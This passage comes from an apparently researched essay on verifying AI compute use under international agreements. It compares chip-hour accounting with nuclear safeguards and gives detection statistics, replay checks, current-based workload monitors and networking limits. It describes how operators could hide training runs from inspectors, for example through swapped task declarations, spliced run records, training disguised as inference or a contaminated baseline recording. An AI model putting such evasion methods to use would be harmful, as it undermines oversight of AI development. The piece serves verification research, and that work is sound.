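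A power reading may also fit more than one kind of work. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and a second server 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs B on the first server and A on the second, completing 200 operations of each, but declares the reverse assignment, with only 100 of each. Both power readings match the declaration, and half the work stays secret. Inspectors could guard against this by rejecting declarations in which swapping the tasks between servers would have produced much more work.

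Idle time is the last large entry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which 7% of a company's computing capacity is idle, including spare machines, broken machines and new racks not yet in use. In the million-chip example, 7% is enough for almost nine threshold runs. Electricity meters can confirm that a chip is switched off, but a spare that is kept running needs closer monitoring.

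### How large a hidden run the account would reveal

The alarm calculation is the same as for plutonium. For a 95% chance of detecting a threshold run and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the uncertainty of the account must be at most 0.24% of the year's chip-hours (0.8% / 3.29).

Suppose the million chips are at 100 sites of equal size, and the inspectors' estimate for each site has an independent error of 5%. Many of these errors cancel, leaving 5% / √100 = 0.5% in the total. Suppose inspectors also make the same wrong assumption everywhere, for example about the share of peak speed, and it biases every estimate by 1%. This shared error does not cancel:

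total uncertainty = √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1%

Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of detecting hidden use of 3.7% of the chip-hours, or 4.6 threshold runs, and an 18% chance of detecting a single run.

| Independent error at each site | Shared error | Total uncertainty | Threshold runs detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.1% | 4.6 |
| 2.5% | 1% | 1.0% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.9 |
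| 5% | None | 0.5% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9 |

As at the reprocessing plant, halving the shared error helps far more than halving the independent one. To detect a single run reliably, inspectors would have to reduce both errors to about a fifth of their original size.

The 0.5% also holds only if the errors at different sites are independent. A government that controls all 100 sites could declare the kinds of work for which inspectors' estimates are most generous. If it gained 5% at every site, it could hide six threshold runs in an account that appeared to balance.

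Closing the account more often helps detect a run that a developer completes quickly. A run completed within one quarter uses 3.25% of that quarter's chip-hours, so an uncertainty of about 1% is enough to detect it. With the original errors of 5% and 1% in each quarterly account, a single test would detect such a run about 90% of the time. If inspectors test all four quarters and keep the false alarm probability for the year to 5%, the detection probability falls to about 75%.

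A developer could spread the run over the year, as in a protracted diversion of plutonium. The run would then use only 0.8% of each quarter's chip-hours, and the chance of an alarm in any one quarter would be about 6%.

### How chip-hours differ from plutonium

In relative terms, the accounting problem is about eight times easier for the chips than for the example reprocessing plant:

| | Reprocessing plant | One million H100s |
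|---|---|---|
| Amount to detect | 8 kg of plutonium | One threshold run |
| Share of the yearly total | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Uncertainty needed | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| Uncertainty in the examples | 0.34–1% | 1.1% |
| Smallest amount detected with 95% probability | 11–33 significant quantities | 4.6 threshold runs |

The figures for the plant are based on decades of inspection data, whereas those for the chips are assumptions. Nobody has yet tested compute accounting against a government trying to cheat.

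Nobody can store chip-hours, so an owner whose chip sits idle in March cannot use those hours in April. An account of chip-hours therefore has no opening or closing stock, and inspectors do not have to measure anything like the nuclear material that gets stuck in a plant's pipes and gloveboxes. But they also cannot recover chip-hours they missed, because a chip-hour leaves behind only records and whatever the chip produced, whereas a plant operator can clean out the equipment and find lost plutonium years later.

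The results of computation can accumulate, however, because developers save a model and continue training it later. If training takes 6 × 10^25 operations in each of two consecutive quarters, neither quarter's total reaches 10^26, but the resulting model has received 1.2 × 10^26. Inspectors would have to trace each model back through its earlier versions and add up all the computation, including any done before the agreement began.

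### Checking declared work by repeating it

Inspectors can check a declared training run months later because a computation, unlike the dissolution of fuel, can be repeated. The operator keeps the training data, the code and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors choose some of the intervals between snapshots at random, repeat the training from the earlier snapshot and check whether the result matches the later one.

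They need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the operator has invented 50 of them, checking about 58 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the invented ones. Inspectors use the same calculation to decide how many cans of plutonium to remeasure.

The snapshots contain the operator's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose doing the checks on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, though no such cluster exists yet. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, and the operator would control what information leaves the building.

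Repeating an honest run may not give exactly the same result, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding. Developers can avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic when a finished model is answering requests. In training, inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and someone could try to hide cheating within that allowance.

An operator could also cheat without failing a random check. It could join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Only the interval at the join would be wrong, so a small sample would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues suggest applying a test that takes little computation to every interval, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model's numbers. An operator could also declare the same run twice under different names, or include useless calculations in the code and never perform them. Either would make the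 declared work appear to take more chip-hours than it did. Inspectors would have to search for duplicate runs and examine the code for useless calculations, and examining the code looks like the hardest of these tasks.

Cryptography may eventually make some of these checks unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. The developers suggest that such proofs could help verify limits on AI development. Such a proof would confirm a declared use but would not reveal what the company's other chips were doing.

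### Recognizing training from the electric current

Inspectors could also try to recognize the type of work from outside the chip. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip, using a coil around the supply cable. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (idling and answering requests), then tested whether it flagged training as unusual. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise them. When training alternated with permitted work, the model detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

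The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, a million monitored chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these, since a threshold run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the supposedly permitted work, the monitor could miss later training without raising any false alarms. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant have the same difficulty establishing a baseline free of theft. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code while they make the recording. But operators would have to give inspectors access to the code again after every major change, and inspectors might not be sure the chips were running the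 code they were shown.

### Ruling chips out

Inspectors would not have to estimate how much computation a chip did if they could show that it was unable to take part in a large training run. In such a run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but answering written requests requires fast connections only within a small group of chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code.

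This would shrink the balance. If 800,000 of the million chips were in such groups, inspectors would need to account only for the other 200,000. A threshold run would then be 4% of the yearly chip-hours in the balance instead of 0.8%. If the 200,000 chips were at 20 of the 100 sites, and the errors stayed at 5% and 1%, the smallest amount inspectors could detect with 95% probability would fall from 4.6 threshold runs to 1.2.

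No improvement in measurement discussed so far achieves as much for so little money. But the slow connections would also hamper legitimate work with images and video. Developers are also finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so inspectors would have to tighten the limits as those methods improved.

### Exact logs and disputed categories

A data center's software can log which job ran on which chip and for how long, without the uncertainty of sampling a tank. But outsiders may not be able to trust the log or agree on what each job was for.

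These questions became more pressing in 2026, when researchers and some AI companies began to discuss "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every such plan needs verified compute accounts, unless it involves switching the chips off. Without these accounts, a company could do prohibited work on chips that nobody was monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of computing capacity among the figures the company wants to publish. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

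Dean and Larsen give the most detailed plan. Each company would log the chip-hours, user, chip type and purpose of every job, classify the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it claims do not make its models more capable. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen.

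Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that is 6% of all chip-hours, it would equal more than seven threshold runs in the million-chip example. But their plan has a different aim. In their example, a company reduces the computing capacity it uses to make models more capable from 66% of its total to 20%. An error of six percentage points would make the measurement of that change less precise but could not hide the change.

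Classifying the computation may be harder than adding it up, because some work fits more than one category. A company may answer customers' questions and later train on the conversations, or run a safety experiment that also improves its models. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer overcounting to undercounting, because companies would relabel their work to stay under a limit. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be the most robust definition, but would remove the incentive to shift computing capacity to safety research.

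Nuclear accounting has no real equivalent of this problem, because a chemist can determine whether the material in a tank is plutonium, even though inspectors and operators may disagree about how much is there.

### Better algorithms shrink the run that matters

A significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades, but the size of a dangerous training run falls as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If 10^26 operations are just enough for a dangerous model today, the requirement would fall as follows:

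| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for 90 days | Share of the million chips' yearly chip-hours | Uncertainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,500 | 0.8% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.004% | 0.001% |

After one year, inspectors would need nearly the same relative accuracy as at the example reprocessing plant. After two years, they would need far greater accuracy than any estimate based on power use or the share of peak speed could provide.

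The stock of chips is also growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the share needed for a dangerous run would fall by a factor of 15 each year instead of 6.

The sixfold figure is disputed. The title of a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a rate ten times as high for matching capabilities that others have already reached. The discussion under the post includes figures of 16- to 26-fold a year for some levels of capability. Part of the disagreement is about how to treat a few unusual models, and leading companies do not publish how much computation they used for most of their models.

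A recent disclosure suggests that a limit of 10^26 operations may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An agreement that banned only larger training runs would have allowed those models.

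In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements based on counting computation, since smaller, unmonitored groups of chips might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. The statement covers most of the year's models, so both readings are possible.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. An overestimate would be dangerous in a compute account. If inspectors believed that a declared run took 10^26 operations when it took half as many, they would attribute to it about 35 million chip-hours that could have gone to something else. Inspectors with access to a company's logs should make much better estimates than outside analysts, so the error mainly shows how unreliable an account would be without that access.

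An agreement could also limit what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on how well a newly trained model predicts text. Better algorithms would not make such a limit obsolete in the same way, because it applies to the result. But Kaplan points out that the measure does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Inspectors would also still need an account of a company's chips to know that it had no undeclared models.

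### Whether the accounts could support an agreement

The best argument for optimism is that inspectors could watch each chip separately instead of relying on the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known chips to keep working as the threshold falls for this reason. If a monitor can detect training on one chip, it can do so whether the forbidden run needs 30,000 chips or 300. When inspectors cannot verify what a chip is doing, they could require the operator to switch it off or, as a last resort, have power cut to the whole site.

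This is a good answer to the problem of accumulating errors, but it depends on monitors that recognize training even when a government with large resources is disguising it. Kimpson's results are encouraging, but they come from about a day of recordings. Scher and Thiergart thought that a developer might make training look like ordinary use by running it about 20% slower, which a government could easily tolerate.

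Another objection is that training may be the wrong thing to look for. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the future danger to come from further training of existing models and from running them in large numbers. An agreement that had to limit those activities could not treat answering requests as harmless, and answering requests uses more than half of all chip-hours in the million-chip example.

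Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They think measurements from outside the chip are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computation would not matter much. In their view, an agreement could not prevent the spread of a given capability forever, but it could give governments time to prepare defenses. For that purpose, an account that can detect five threshold runs but would miss one would still be useful if a dangerous model needed several runs' worth of computation, but of little use if a single run were enough.

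The tools for verifying AI workloads are not yet ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better verification would then let them reopen. A reprocessing plant's operator keeps working unless inspectors find evidence of a loss, but under such a treaty, chips would stay off until their owner could show what they would be doing. An uncertain account would therefore count against the owner, who would have a strong reason to make it easy to check.
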